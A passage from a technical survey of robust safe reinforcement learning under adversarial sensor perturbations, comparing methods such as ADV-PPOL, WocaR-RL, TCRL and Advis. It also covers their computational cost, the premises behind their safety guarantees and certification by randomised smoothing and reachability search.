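Training against a weak adversary is more dangerous when there is a cost limit, because the policy uses up any margin below the limit. The learner adjusts the multiplier λ by comparing the cost under its training adversary with the limit κ. If that adversary is weak, the measured cost is low, so λ falls and the policy moves closer to the line until the measured cost reaches κ. A stronger attack then pushes the cost above κ.

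For example, the car that must stay at least 30 cm from the line learns to hold a reading of 40 cm if it trains against the full sensor error of 10 cm. If the training adversary shifts the reading by only 6 cm, the car learns to hold a reading of 36 cm. The constraint looks satisfied throughout training, but on the road the car can end up 26 cm from the line.

BARPO's choice of adversary is a particular risk here. In Car-Run, MAD left the ordinary policy's cost at 0.04, while the maximum-cost adversary raised it to 184. A multiplier updated only on episodes run under MAD would therefore not rise.

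Reward-preserving attacks have a different problem. A policy may be able to keep a good share of the reward only by breaking the cost limit, so the rule would have to require that some policy can still meet the limit under attack. Even then, the rule would weaken the attack most where errors are hardest to recover from. If the sensor can fail on the bridge, the car should not cross with that sensor, and training with a weakened attack would hide this.

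Under a cost limit, training against the strongest adversary can also get stuck on a policy of standing still. A car that stands still incurs no cost under any attack, and when λ is high, any small movement can lower its penalised return. This may explain the SA-PPOL runs in which robots almost stopped earning reward, although nobody has tested this.

Weakening the adversary only early in training avoids much of the risk. ADV-PPOL and BARPO both start with a small ε and raise it to its full value before training ends, so the final policy has trained against the whole perturbation set. Another option would be to update the policy against a weaker adversary but set λ from the cost under the strongest one available. This would keep λ from falling too early, but it could also drive λ up without exposing the policy to the readings that cause the violations. None of the papers discussed here tests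 this combination.

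## Computing cost in high dimensions, and ways to lower it

Training against the whole perturbation set takes much more computation than ordinary training, because the learner has to find a harmful reading before it can learn from one. If a round of training covers 20,000 states and the gradient search takes 10 steps in each, the search adds 200,000 gradient evaluations, each a forward and backward pass through the policy and the cost critic.

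Published experiments go far beyond this. ADV-PPOL's search allows up to 200 updates for each reading. In Car-Run, it trained on 100 batches of 40,000 steps, which requires 800 million gradient evaluations if no search stops early. Ant-Circle took 800 batches of 80,000 steps, or 64 million searches. At 10 milliseconds each, the upper end of the reported range, those searches would take 7.4 days one after another, or just under two days if spread evenly over the four processors each agent had. Training took between 4 hours (Car-Run) and 7 days (Ant-Circle).

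Computation time also depends on when the search runs. ADV-PPOL attacks the agent while it is moving, so the simulator must wait for each search to finish before taking the next step. SA-PPOL and SAFER perturb stored states, so a computer can search thousands of them at once. For the 20,000 states above, that means ten large operations in a row instead of 200,000 small ones, although SAFER's slower policy updates offset some of the time saved.

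Robust training may also need extra networks and more interaction with the environment. ADV-PPOL trains two action critics that PPO does not otherwise need. An adversary trained as an agent needs its own policy and critic, as well as its own interaction with the environment, because it learns by trial and error.

### Training and testing times

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* timed several methods, none with a cost limit, over 2 million training steps each on HalfCheetah. SA-Reg is the penalty on output changes that SA-PPOL uses. Radial trains on the worst loss that any permitted reading could cause, calculated from bounds on the policy's output. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA alternate between training the policy and training an adversary. WocaR-RL and Advis, explained below, are alternatives that need less computation.

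| Method | Total hours | Gathering data | Updating networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no robust training | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| SA-Reg | 2.19 | 0.38 | 1.80 |
| Radial | 2.40 | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 | 0.38 | 2.10 |
| SA-ATLA | 2.53 | 0.77 | 1.73 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 2.83 | 1.73 |
| Advis | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Advis, similar batch size to the others | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.25 |

SA-ATLA spends twice as long gathering data as SA-Reg, which is consistent with its need for a second set of trajectories. PA-ATLA takes two hours longer than SA-ATLA. Most of the extra time probably goes to the gradient calculation it runs at every step to find a false reading that will make the agent take the harmful action its adversary chose. ADV-PPOL also searches at every step while the agent moves, so it should have a similar bottleneck.

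Testing a robust policy can take far more computation than training it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* trained 432 versions of the PA-AD attacker, each with different settings, against each of six policies. The most harmful settings for one policy were rarely the most harmful for another, so reusing a few standard settings can overestimate robustness. The paper therefore used 2,328 trained attackers for each method and task. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* used the same number and reports about 1,382 processor-hours per method and task. Testing eight methods on three robots took about 33,000 processor-hours. Those attackers only lower reward, so testing a policy with a cost limit would also require attackers that raise cost.

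### What more sensor channels do to each method

Exhaustive search is the first method to become infeasible as the number of channels grows. With 10 candidate values per channel, the hybrid car's two observations give 100 candidate readings, which a program can try one by one. With 30 channels there are 10³⁰ candidates, and checking them all for a single state would take about 30 trillion years at a billion per second.

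A gradient step scales much better, because one backward pass computes the slope for every channel at once. In a policy network with two hidden layers of 256 units, going from 17 channels to 111 adds weights only in the first layer, and the two layers together grow from about 70,000 weights to 94,000. Each step therefore takes roughly a third more computation for 6.5 times as many channels. However, the search may still stop at a local maximum, and more channels leave more of the perturbation set unexplored.

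A better search direction can reduce the number of steps needed. For the MAD objective, which looks for the largest change in the policy's output, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tried power iteration. This method shifts the reading by a tiny random amount, computes the gradient there, and moves to the edge of the perturbation set in the direction the gradient gives. One such step found larger changes than ten steps of the usual noisy search. The paper also found that the original code for the usual search, which most later projects copied, had a bug that made the steps too small early in training.

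A learned adversary that outputs sensor readings must produce one number per channel, so its learning problem grows with the number of channels. PA-AD avoids this by choosing among actions, which usually have fewer components. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of adversary on ordinary PPO policies. On Ant, which has 111 channels, PA-AD lowered the reward to −2,580, while the adversary that outputs readings lowered it to −872. On HalfCheetah, which has 17 channels, PA-AD was the weaker attack, lowering the reward to −356 compared with −660. These results would be expected if the number of channels matters, but two robots are not enough to establish that it does.

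Bounds on a network's output take little compute but become loose. Suppose two units both copy a sensor error x between −1 and 1, and the output subtracts one unit from the other. The true output is always 0, but the simplest bounding method tracks a separate range for each unit and so calculates an output range from −2 to 2. Extra input channels widen the ranges in the first layer, and later layers can add more slack. Tighter methods track some of the relationships between units. Even so, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports a large gap between the biggest output change that bounds allowed and the biggest that a gradient search found, with the true maximum somewhere between the two.

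Other methods are limited by time rather than dimension. RHC-UCRL's regret bound, for example, grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

Published tests cover a limited range of observation sizes. Liang and colleagues used simulated robots with 11, 17 or 111 observation channels. They also trained policies on images from four Atari games, where WocaR-RL took about 18 hours, compared with 35 for a version of SA-Reg and 17 for Radial. These games have few possible actions, so the program can check each one separately. ADV-PPOL, SAFER and TCRL, which all have a cost limit, were tested on simulated robots whose observations are quantities such as position and speed, not on images.

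### Worst-case critics

A false reading can harm the car only by changing its action. If a program knows which actions the adversary can provoke in each state, it can estimate the harm without searching for the readings themselves. Liang and colleagues built WocaR-RL on this idea. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the policy would take for some reading in B(s). Their worst-case critic follows the rule

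> Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

This critic accounts for attacks at later steps, which ADV-PPOL's one-step gradient search does not. Liang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates converge to the true worst-case reward.

When the car from the earlier examples is 30 cm from the line, readings from 20 to 40 cm produce steering angles between 0.5 degrees away from the line and 0.5 degrees towards it. The critic only has to search that range for the worst angle, however many sensors the car has.

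In practice, WocaR-RL works as follows.

1. The policy drives without attacks and the learner records the steps.
2. For each recorded next state, the program computes bounds on the policy's output over the whole perturbation set.
3. Fifty gradient steps look for the action within those bounds that has the lowest predicted value.
4. The critic moves its prediction towards the recorded reward plus γ times that value.
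5. The policy update favours actions that do well both with and without an attack. It also penalises changes in the policy's output, most heavily in states where a bad action would lose the most reward.

Loose bounds make the critic pessimistic. If they allow 0.8 degrees of steering instead of 0.5, the critic accounts for actions that no permitted reading can cause. With several actions, the bounds may also allow impossible combinations, such as the worst steering together with the worst throttle when no single reading produces both. With exact calculations, the critic would therefore never overestimate the reward under attack. The actual critic has no such guarantee, because it is a neural network trained on unattacked trips and must evaluate actions that those trips may rarely contain.

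On Walker2d, WocaR-RL achieved a reward of 2,722 under PA-AD, compared with 2,248 for PA-ATLA. Liang and colleagues report that it needed about half the training steps and half the time. Their timing table shows a similar time saving over PA-ATLA, but almost none over the simpler SA-ATLA.

Later tests raise doubts about how much the critic contributes. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tested WocaR-RL without its penalty on output changes, and the lowest return on Walker2d fell to 185. When *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* added a penalty of this kind, the lowest return was 4,444. The original code also computed the critic's bounds for perturbations of ε = 0.01 on every robot, although the test attacks used much larger values, from 0.05 to 0.15.

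### TCRL and perturbations linked over time

Xu and colleagues applied a worst-case critic to cost in TCRL, which they designed for sensor errors that build up. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, their adversary must satisfy

> ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ eₜ, where eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖

The limit eₜ applies to the change between steps, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the limit starts at 1 cm, α is 0.1, and the adversary always pushes the reading as far as it can in the same direction. The error is then 1, 2.1, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.2 cm after each of the first five steps, and it passes 10 cm on the sixth.

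The limit never shrinks, so the link between steps weakens over time. If the total error must also stay within 10 cm, it can change by at most 20 cm, from one extreme to the other. An adversary that holds the error at 10 cm from the sixth step onwards can make that jump by step 24. From then on, it can do anything the ordinary adversary can.

TCRL's critic replaces reward with cost and the minimum with a maximum:

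> Q_c(s, a) = E[ c(s, a) + γ max over a′ in A(s′) of Q_c(s′, a′) ]

The policy must keep this worst-case cost below the threshold, and a multiplier enforces the limit. The set A(s′) includes the actions that any reading within ε could cause, whether or not that reading follows from the previous one. The critic therefore ignores the link between steps and is more conservative than the linked attack requires.

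The printed formula for training the critic has a minimum where this definition has a maximum. With a minimum, the critic would assume that future false readings always steer the car away from danger, and the cost limit would be too easy to meet. The proof in the appendix also uses a minimum, and refers to reward instead of cost. Both match WocaR-RL's derivation, where the minimum is correct, so this may be a copying error. The proof that the updates converge works equally well with a maximum, and anyone implementing the method should use the maximum.

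TCRL also places two constraints on reward. One limits the correlation between rewards at nearby steps. The other limits how quickly the entropy of recent rewards, a measure of how evenly they are spread across bins, can change. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker could otherwise use past rewards to predict future ones and plan a growing attack. But the attack in their experiments uses critics instead of a record of past rewards. The correlation limit could also discourage smooth driving, in which speed, and therefore reward, changes gradually.

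The table compares TCRL with ADV-PPOL trained on the maximum-cost adversary.

| Task | Cost under maximum-cost attack: ADV-PPOL / TCRL | Cost under linked attack: ADV-PPOL / TCRL | TCRL's reward: no attack / linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.58 / 15.56 | 25.32 / 3.84 | 669.34 / 709.40 |
| Ball-Run | 4.58 / 6.62 | 29.32 / 1.56 | 1,031.59 / 1,154.93 |
| Car-Circle | 2.74 / 7.58 | 2.80 / 2.38 | 160.51 / 177.19 |
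| Car-Run | 0.44 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.18 | 759.92 / 899.87 |

Some of the differences in cost are small compared with the variation between episodes. In Ball-Run, for instance, the costs of 4.58 and 6.62 both have standard deviations above 7. Still, in three of the four tasks, TCRL's average cost under the maximum-cost attack is above 5, the limit used in the earlier studies.

The rewards suggest that the linked attack did not work properly against TCRL. The attack is meant to minimise predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, with λ below 1. In Car-Run, this score is about 900 under the attack, but would be about 760 if the readings were left alone. The attack does worse than no attack on this score in all four tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher rewards to TCRL driving defensively when nobody attacks it. This could explain how a false reading might raise its reward, but an effective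 attack would not choose such a reading. TCRL's low cost under this attack is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

The Car-Run result is also surprising because the task rewards speed and penalises speeding, yet TCRL earns a reward of 900 with a cost of only 0.18. The ordinary policy earns 814 without an attack, and 882 when the maximum-cost attack raises its cost to 282.

Tests that removed parts of TCRL give clearer support for the cost critic. Without the worst-case cost constraint, cost under the linked attack rose from 1.56 to 27.60 in Ball-Run and from 0.18 to 20.52 in Car-Run. Under the same attack, the critic alone, without the two reward constraints, kept cost below 3 in all four tasks, but reward fell by between 8% and 29%.

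It is unclear how much computation TCRL needs, because Xu and colleagues report no training times. Their text also describes collecting trips under attack, while their pseudocode only runs the current policy. If training does include attacks, TCRL still has to compute them, and the worst-case critic adds to that computation instead of replacing it.

### Reweighting recorded trips

Advis, the method introduced in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, needs neither an extra critic nor extra trips. It estimates the return under attack by giving some recorded trips more weight than others. If an attack would make the actions in a trip more likely, that trip counts for more. The weight of a trip is

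> π_wc(a₀ | s₀)/π(a₀ | s₀) × π_wc(a₁ | s₁)/π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here π is the policy that drove the trip and π_wc approximates the policy under attack. Advis computes bounds on the policy's output, then assigns the lowest probability the bounds allow to each action that turned out better than expected, and the highest to each action that turned out worse. Since it does this separately for every action, the probabilities may not add up to 1. The estimate is therefore not exactly the return under any single attack.

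Long trips make the weights unstable. If an attack makes each recorded action 5% less likely, the weight of a 200-step trip is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A few unusual trips can then dominate the average. Advis reduces this problem by increasing ε gradually and by calculating weights over short stretches of a trip. The most stable version also rescales the weights at each step so they add to 1. However, short stretches can miss harm that builds up slowly.

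With a similar batch size, Advis trained in 1.67 hours, 24% less than SA-Reg and 63% less than PA-ATLA. The faster time of 0.87 hours comes partly from running five simulators in parallel instead of two, so it is weak evidence of the method's own speed.

Advis has no cost constraint. The same weights could be applied to recorded costs, but this would work poorly for a policy that rarely breaks its limit. If the car never crosses the line in the recorded trips, every weighted average of the costs is zero, even if a small sensor error would make the car cross it. A worst-case cost critic trained on the same trips would have a similar lack of examples.

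### Penalties that set their own weight

Penalising changes in the policy's output is a simpler alternative to training under attack. It needs no extra episodes or critics, but someone has to choose the penalty's weight. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes adjusting the weight during training, much as the primal-dual method adjusts the multiplier on the safety cost. The weight rises if the estimated loss of reward under attack exceeds a tolerance, such as 20% of the normal return, and falls otherwise.

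The estimate relies on a theorem that limits this loss to at most

> 2R/(1 − γ)² × the average change in the policy's output probabilities

R is the largest possible reward or penalty at a single step. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front is 20,000. If an attack changes the probabilities by 0.1% on average, the limit on the loss is 20. At 1% it is 200, the full difference between the best and worst possible returns, so the theorem no longer gives a useful limit. The practical version estimates R from recorded trips and rescales the gradients so that the large factor doesn't overwhelm the reward.

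The resulting methods are called RaC-SA and RaC-Radial. The table shows the lowest average return under any of the trained attackers, and the training time. The Advis results are for the version with five simulators.

| Method | Hours | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 2.19 | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RaC-SA | 2.50 | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 2.53 | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
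| RaC-Radial | 3.01 | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 2.76 | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| Advis | 0.87 | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 |

PA-ATLA took the longest to train, yet every other method in the table did better on HalfCheetah and Hopper. So for ordinary reward, faster training need not mean a less robust policy. Adjusting the weight automatically adds 19 minutes to the training time of SA-Reg and 29 to that of Radial combined with SA-Reg. It could save time overall because the designer no longer has to try several weights, but the designer now has to choose the tolerance. The paper tested tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50%, and the choice mattered a great deal. Under one family of attacks, RaC-Radial earned 888 on HalfCheetah with a tolerance of 10% and 4,680 with 20%.

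The constraint in these methods applies to lost reward, so it does not prevent an attack that raises both reward and cost. The original SA-PPOL, which combines a fixed-weight penalty of this kind with a cost limit, exceeded that limit under the critic-based attacks. A designer could add a second multiplier for cost under attack, but would still need a reliable estimate of that cost.

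## Which safety guarantees hold after robust training

The main safety guarantee for robust training rests on the cost of a policy under attack. Liu and colleagues give it for a finished policy π:

> if V_c(π∘ν\*) ≤ κ for the maximum-cost adversary ν\*, then V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ for every adversary ν that keeps ν(s) in B(s)

This follows from the definition of ν\*, since no permitted adversary causes more cost. One test therefore covers ordinary sensor errors, attacks not yet invented, and adversaries that act at random. It also covers an adversary that remembers the whole trip, because remembering gives it no advantage against a policy that acts only on the current reading.

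### Four premises

The guarantee requires finding the true maximum-cost adversary, but gradient search often finds a weaker one. If the search falls short of the worst cost by Δ, a policy that meets the cost limit κ in testing can have a worst cost of up to κ + Δ, and the tester doesn't know Δ. In Drone-Run, policies trained against the maximum-cost adversary had an average cost of 3.00 under that adversary but 13.48 under the maximum-reward adversary. Judging by these averages, Δ was at least 10.48, more than twice the limit of 5.

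The measured cost also has to be accurate, but V_c is an expectation and a test averages a limited number of episodes. Liu and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each of five policies, and the average cost of 3.00 in Drone-Run has a standard deviation of 6.5. For a single policy with that average and spread, 50 episodes leave a margin of error of about 1.8, so its true cost could be 4.8. The guarantee also applies to each policy separately, and an average over all five can hide one with a much higher cost. Four policies with a cost of 1 and a fifth with a cost of 11 would also average 3.

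The guarantee holds only if the perturbations met after deployment lie in the perturbation set. Suppose the set allows errors of up to 10 cm, and the car's real sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 cm. A single error exceeds 10 cm only 1.2% of the time, but if the errors are independent, about 92% of 200-step trips contain at least one error that large. It may do no harm, but the guarantee no longer applies to that trip. Errors that build up over time are covered only while they stay in the set. ADV-PPOL had a high cost in Ball-Run under the linked attacks of Xu and colleagues, so either the errors left the perturbation set used in training or the training search had missed them.

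Finally, the guarantee holds only in the environment used in the test. On a wet road the same false reading can move the car further, a problem that robust CMDPs address. The mix of starting states must also stay the same, because V_c averages over them. Suppose the attacked car has a cost of 2 on wide roads and 14 on narrow ones. If a fifth of trips start on narrow roads, its expected cost is 4.4, within the limit of 5. If half do, its expected cost is 8, even with the same policy and adversary.

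### The weaker guarantee for the maximum-reward adversary

For a policy that meets the cost limit under the maximum-reward adversary, Liu and colleagues prove only that no permitted perturbation can make it tempting, meaning that it earns more reward than the best safe policy. The policy is safe under that adversary, so it earns no more than the best safe policy, and every other adversary leaves it with the same reward or less.

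This guarantee doesn't rule out perturbations that lower reward and raise cost. If the best safe policy earns 13, an attack that leaves the car with a reward of 4 and a cost of 30 is compatible with the guarantee. A milder case occurred in Drone-Circle. Policies trained against the maximum-reward adversary met the cost limit under that adversary, but the maximum-cost adversary lowered their reward from 358 to 289 and raised their cost to 6.77.

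The experiments still slightly favoured training against the maximum-reward adversary, but they compare two imperfect searches, while the theory compares perfect adversaries.

### Bounds from the policy's sensitivity

Another kind of guarantee applies to a policy that is safe without attacks. It bounds the damage an attack can do by how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its input, and it doesn't require a search for the worst perturbation. A policy has sensitivity L if changing its input by a distance x changes its action distribution by at most Lx in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions.

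Suppose the adversary falsifies the reading in one state s and then leaves. Liu and colleagues prove that this raises the expected cost by at most

> 2Lε × C × ( p_s + γ/(1 − γ) )

C is the highest cost of a single step, and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state directly from s. The factor 2Lε limits the total change in the action probabilities. The remaining factor is the most that any action could cost, which is C with probability p_s at this step and C at every later step.

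They take the p_s term as a reason to keep a distance from unsafe states. At γ = 0.99, however, reducing p_s from 1 to 0 lowers the last bracket only from 100 to 99, because the bound still allows for an unsafe state at every later step. Keeping a distance from unsafe states therefore barely improves the bound.

For an adversary that attacks throughout the episode, the bound becomes

> V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC × ( 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² ) × ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

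Here p is the highest p_s in any state. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05, C = p = 1 and L = 1, the bound exceeds κ by 0.1 × (100 + 1,980) × 100 = 20,800. The bound is not useful at this value of L, because even a car that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of only 100. The table shows how small L has to be before the bound is useful.

| Sensitivity L | Largest change in action probabilities, Lε | One-step bound | Excess over κ allowed for the episode |
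|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10 | 20,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1 | 298 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.01 | 1 |

With κ = 5, the bound is informative only when the excess is below 95, which requires L to be just under 0.05 or smaller. Even L = 0.01 guarantees only that the cost is at most about 17. To guarantee a cost of at most 10, L must be about 0.0046 or less.

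Few useful policies are so insensitive. The car in the earlier examples steers 0.05 degrees for every centimetre of its reading, so a 10 cm error shifts its steering by 0.5 degrees. If the policy adds random steering noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, that shift changes the action probabilities by up to 38 percentage points. Keeping the change to 0.25 percentage points would require limiting the shift to about 0.003 degrees. Without random noise, any change in the action, however small, gives a total variation distance of 1, the maximum.

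The bound loosens quickly as the horizon grows. At L = 0.01, the allowed excess is 12 for γ = 0.99 and 56 for γ = 0.995, the value used in the experiments. The bound is informative only for short tasks or policies that nearly ignore the perturbed sensor, and only if someone can prove that L holds in every state.

Liu and colleagues call their bounds tight because the excess vanishes when ε or L is zero. The bounds are therefore exact when the attack has no effect, but they may be loose otherwise. A standard identity for comparing two policies gives a smaller excess, the one-step bound multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). This excess is 1,000 at L = 1 and 10 at L = 0.01, so the conclusion is much the same.

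SAFER has a similar bound, in which the KL limit ξ̃ on false readings replaces L. Liu and colleagues argue that this improves on ordinary training, where L may be unlimited. The bound is still far too large to certify anything. Suppose ξ̃ = 0.012, the smallest value in the main experiments, and the limit holds in every state instead of on average. At γ = 0.99, with the highest step cost and p both 1, the bound allows an excess of about 25,000. To allow less than 95, ξ̃ would have to be more than 600 times smaller.

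### Four meanings of "safe"

All these guarantees limit the *expected* cost, and Liu and colleagues note that a single trajectory may exceed the limit. A designer might want to limit at least three other things.

| What is limited | Requirement | Robust methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | the average over episodes is at most κ | ADV-PPOL, TCRL, virtual transitions, the robust CMDP methods |
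| Cost in each episode | no episode exceeds the limit, or the agent never enters an unsafe state | DRAC |
| Cost in the tail | the worst few per cent of episodes stay within a limit | none of the training methods above that have a cost threshold |
| Cost during training | the agent does little harm while it learns | SAFER and virtual transitions in experiments, RHC-UCRL through its violation bound |

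The difference can be large. The policy that never crosses the line on nineteen trips and spends the twentieth entirely over it has an expected cost of 5, but its average cost over the worst 5% of trips, known as conditional value at risk, is 100. An expected cost of 5 does limit high-cost trips a little. At most one trip in ten can have a cost of 50 or more, because otherwise those trips alone would push the average above 5.

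Published results show that some episodes can exceed the limit even when the average is within it. In Drone-Run, the average was 3.00 and the limit was 5. If every episode had stayed within the limit, the standard deviation could have been at most 2.45. The reported value is 6.5, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit. In Ant-Circle, the same method's policies averaged 1.24 without any attack, with a standard deviation of 4.7, so some of those episodes exceeded the limit too.

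A designer can move an expected-cost limit towards the second meaning by redefining cost. If the car incurs a cost of 1 the first time it crosses the line and nothing afterwards, then, without discounting, κ = 0.01 limits crossings to one trip in a hundred. This makes the cost signal rarer and harder for a critic to learn. Neither definition limits the cost incurred during training.

### Safety margins and feasibility

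The simplest way to protect against a failed assumption is to train with a margin. A designer who needs a cost of at most 5 can train with a limit of κ = 3, or train against sensor errors of 15 cm when the actual errors reach 10 cm.

Liu and colleagues show that if the agent can mix policies, the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a convex set. Each additional unit of safety margin therefore reduces reward by at least as much as the one before. For example, suppose the agent can mix the earlier safe policy (reward 10, cost 2), the tempting policy (reward 20, cost 12) and a parked car (reward 0, cost 0). The best mixture earns 13 when the cost limit κ is 5 and 11 when it is 3, so each unit of margin reduces reward by one. Below κ = 2, the agent has to mix in the parked car, and each unit of margin reduces reward by five.

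A larger ε gives the adversary more choices, so fewer policies meet the limit, and eventually none may. Suppose a car has 80 cm of free space across its lane and must stay at least 30 cm from both lines. Its true distance from the left line must be between 30 and 50 cm. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 10 cm, the only reading the car can safely hold is 40 cm. If it can be wrong by up to 15 cm, holding a reading of 40 cm could leave the car anywhere from 25 to 55 cm from the left line, and no other reading is safe either. If the car must rely on this sensor, the only safe choice is not to drive, and if stopping on the road also counts as harm, no policy is feasible.

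A primal-dual learner has no step that detects when no policy can meet the cost limit κ. Measured cost stays above κ, so the multiplier λ keeps rising and reward matters less and less. λ also rises for a while when a feasible policy exists but the learner has not found it yet, so a rising λ alone does not show that the limit is impossible to meet.

### Certifying a finished policy

An attack gives only a lower bound on a policy's worst-case cost. Certification proves an upper bound for a trained policy that holds under every permitted perturbation. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certified reward on two Atari games, a driving simulator and a cart balancing a pole. Over a wide range of attack sizes, one of its certificates equalled the reward that remained under a gradient attack, so the worst-case reward is known exactly there.

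They also found policies that did equally well under attack but had very different certificates, so testing against a list of attacks would not distinguish them. Attackers can also design a new attack against a specific defence, as has happened with several robust training methods. A valid certificate covers such an attack if it stays within the certified perturbations.

Most of these certificates rely on randomised smoothing, which works as follows.

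1. At every step, the program adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each sensor channel, and the policy acts on the noisy reading.
2. The tester runs many episodes this way, with no adversary, and records the totals.
3. A theorem limits how much worse those totals could be if an adversary also shifted the readings.

If an adversary's shift is small compared with σ, the noisy readings look much the same with or without it, so the episodes cannot turn out very differently. The certificate applies only to the policy with the noise, so the noise must stay on after deployment.

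Suppose the car crosses the line on 1% of its noisy trips. Let B be the adversary's budget for the whole trip, the square root of the sum of all its squared shifts. The probability of crossing under attack is then at most

> Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.01) + B/σ )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At B = σ, the limit is 9.2%. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved the lemma needed to apply this to agents. Earlier versions of the argument assumed the shifts were fixed in advance, but an adversary facing an agent can choose each shift after seeing the effect of the last one.

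The main obstacle to smoothing is the size of the adversary's budget, B. An adversary that can shift a single reading by ε at each of H steps has B = ε√H, which is about 14ε over 200 steps. With errors of 10 cm, keeping B equal to σ requires adding noise of 1.4 metres, and no car could hold its lane with that much noise. If every one of n sensor channels can be off by ε, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the budget grows by another factor of √n. Smoothing therefore suits short episodes, small errors and tasks that tolerate a lot of noise.

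#### Averages and percentiles

Wu and colleagues derive bounds on both the mean and the percentiles of the total reward, and the two behave very differently. The mean can fall by at most

> (highest possible total − lowest possible total) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ

Their method would apply equally to cost. With 200 steps, a total cost between 0 and 200, and ε a tenth of σ, the bound on the mean allows an increase of 226, which is more than the whole range. The percentile bound is still useful with the same numbers. Under any permitted attack, the 95th percentile of cost is no higher than the 99.9th percentile without an attack. Estimating the 99.9th percentile well would take thousands of episodes, but the result would limit the tail of the cost distribution. None of the cost-limited training methods above does this.

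The strength of the certificates depended as much on the game as on the method. Policies for Freeway had far stronger certificates than policies for Pong. On Pong, one method gave a non-zero bound only for small attacks and little noise.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, criticise the earlier bounds as loose and certify the mean reward by optimisation. They find the lowest mean reward under any probability distribution over episodes that is close enough to the unattacked one. This can be computed because an equivalent problem has only two unknown numbers. They choose these numbers using a small sample of episodes, then calculate the bound and its confidence level from a larger, separate sample. Their bounds were tighter than those of earlier methods and also covered perturbed actions.

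Any choice of the two numbers gives a valid bound, so the certificate still holds if a poor optimiser makes it weaker. An attack that uses a poor optimiser, however, makes the policy look safer than it is.

#### Certificates for risk-averse policies

A mean says little about rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend *ReCePS* to a measure that penalises variation in the total reward X:

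> (1/β) × log E[exp(βX)], with β below zero

For small β, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. At β = −0.1, a policy that always earns a reward of 10 scores 10, while one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability scores 5.7. A certified score also limits the probability of low rewards. If the score at β = −0.6 is at least 10 under every attack, the probability of a reward of 5 or less is at most exp(−0.6 × 5), or about 5%.

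Certified bounds on reward were calculated at 99% confidence for a lunar lander, a cart-pole and a machine that wears out. The machine's repair costs count as negative reward, with no separate cost threshold.

More risk-averse training generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large perturbations, but only up to a point. For the lander, the bounds improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The machine-repair task illustrates a possible reason. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, at a level of wear where a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change the decision, but a policy that is too risk-averse makes many unnecessary repairs.

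The certificate has two limits. The proof assumes that the adversary uses its whole budget on the first observation. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* derived this as the worst case for Gaussian noise and the ℓ₂ norm, but Li and colleagues assume it for other norms too. The tested budgets were also large compared with the noise, ranging up to 1 when the lander's noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. At a budget of only 0.2, the attack can already shift the distribution of noisy first readings by 95% in total variation, so the ℓ₁ certificate can rule out almost no outcomes.

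#### Proving that no unsafe state is reachable

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) certifies safety directly, for each episode rather than on average. Its method starts from a given state and builds a tree of every possible outcome, with a branch for each action that a permitted perturbation could trigger. If no branch reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, the policy is safe for that many steps against every permitted attack.

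The method requires a deterministic environment and a simulator that can compute the next state for any action. The tree of action sequences also grows very fast. With five possible actions, it contains about 30 billion sequences of 15 steps. The program had to search less than 5% of the tree, but the tests covered only 5, 10 or 15 steps, and 15 steps is 1.5 seconds of driving for a car that acts ten times a second.

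Training used image perturbations of 1 to 3 brightness levels out of 255. Standard adversarial training gave no meaningful certificate, so policies need both training designed for certification and a program that can certify them.

### What an evaluation should report

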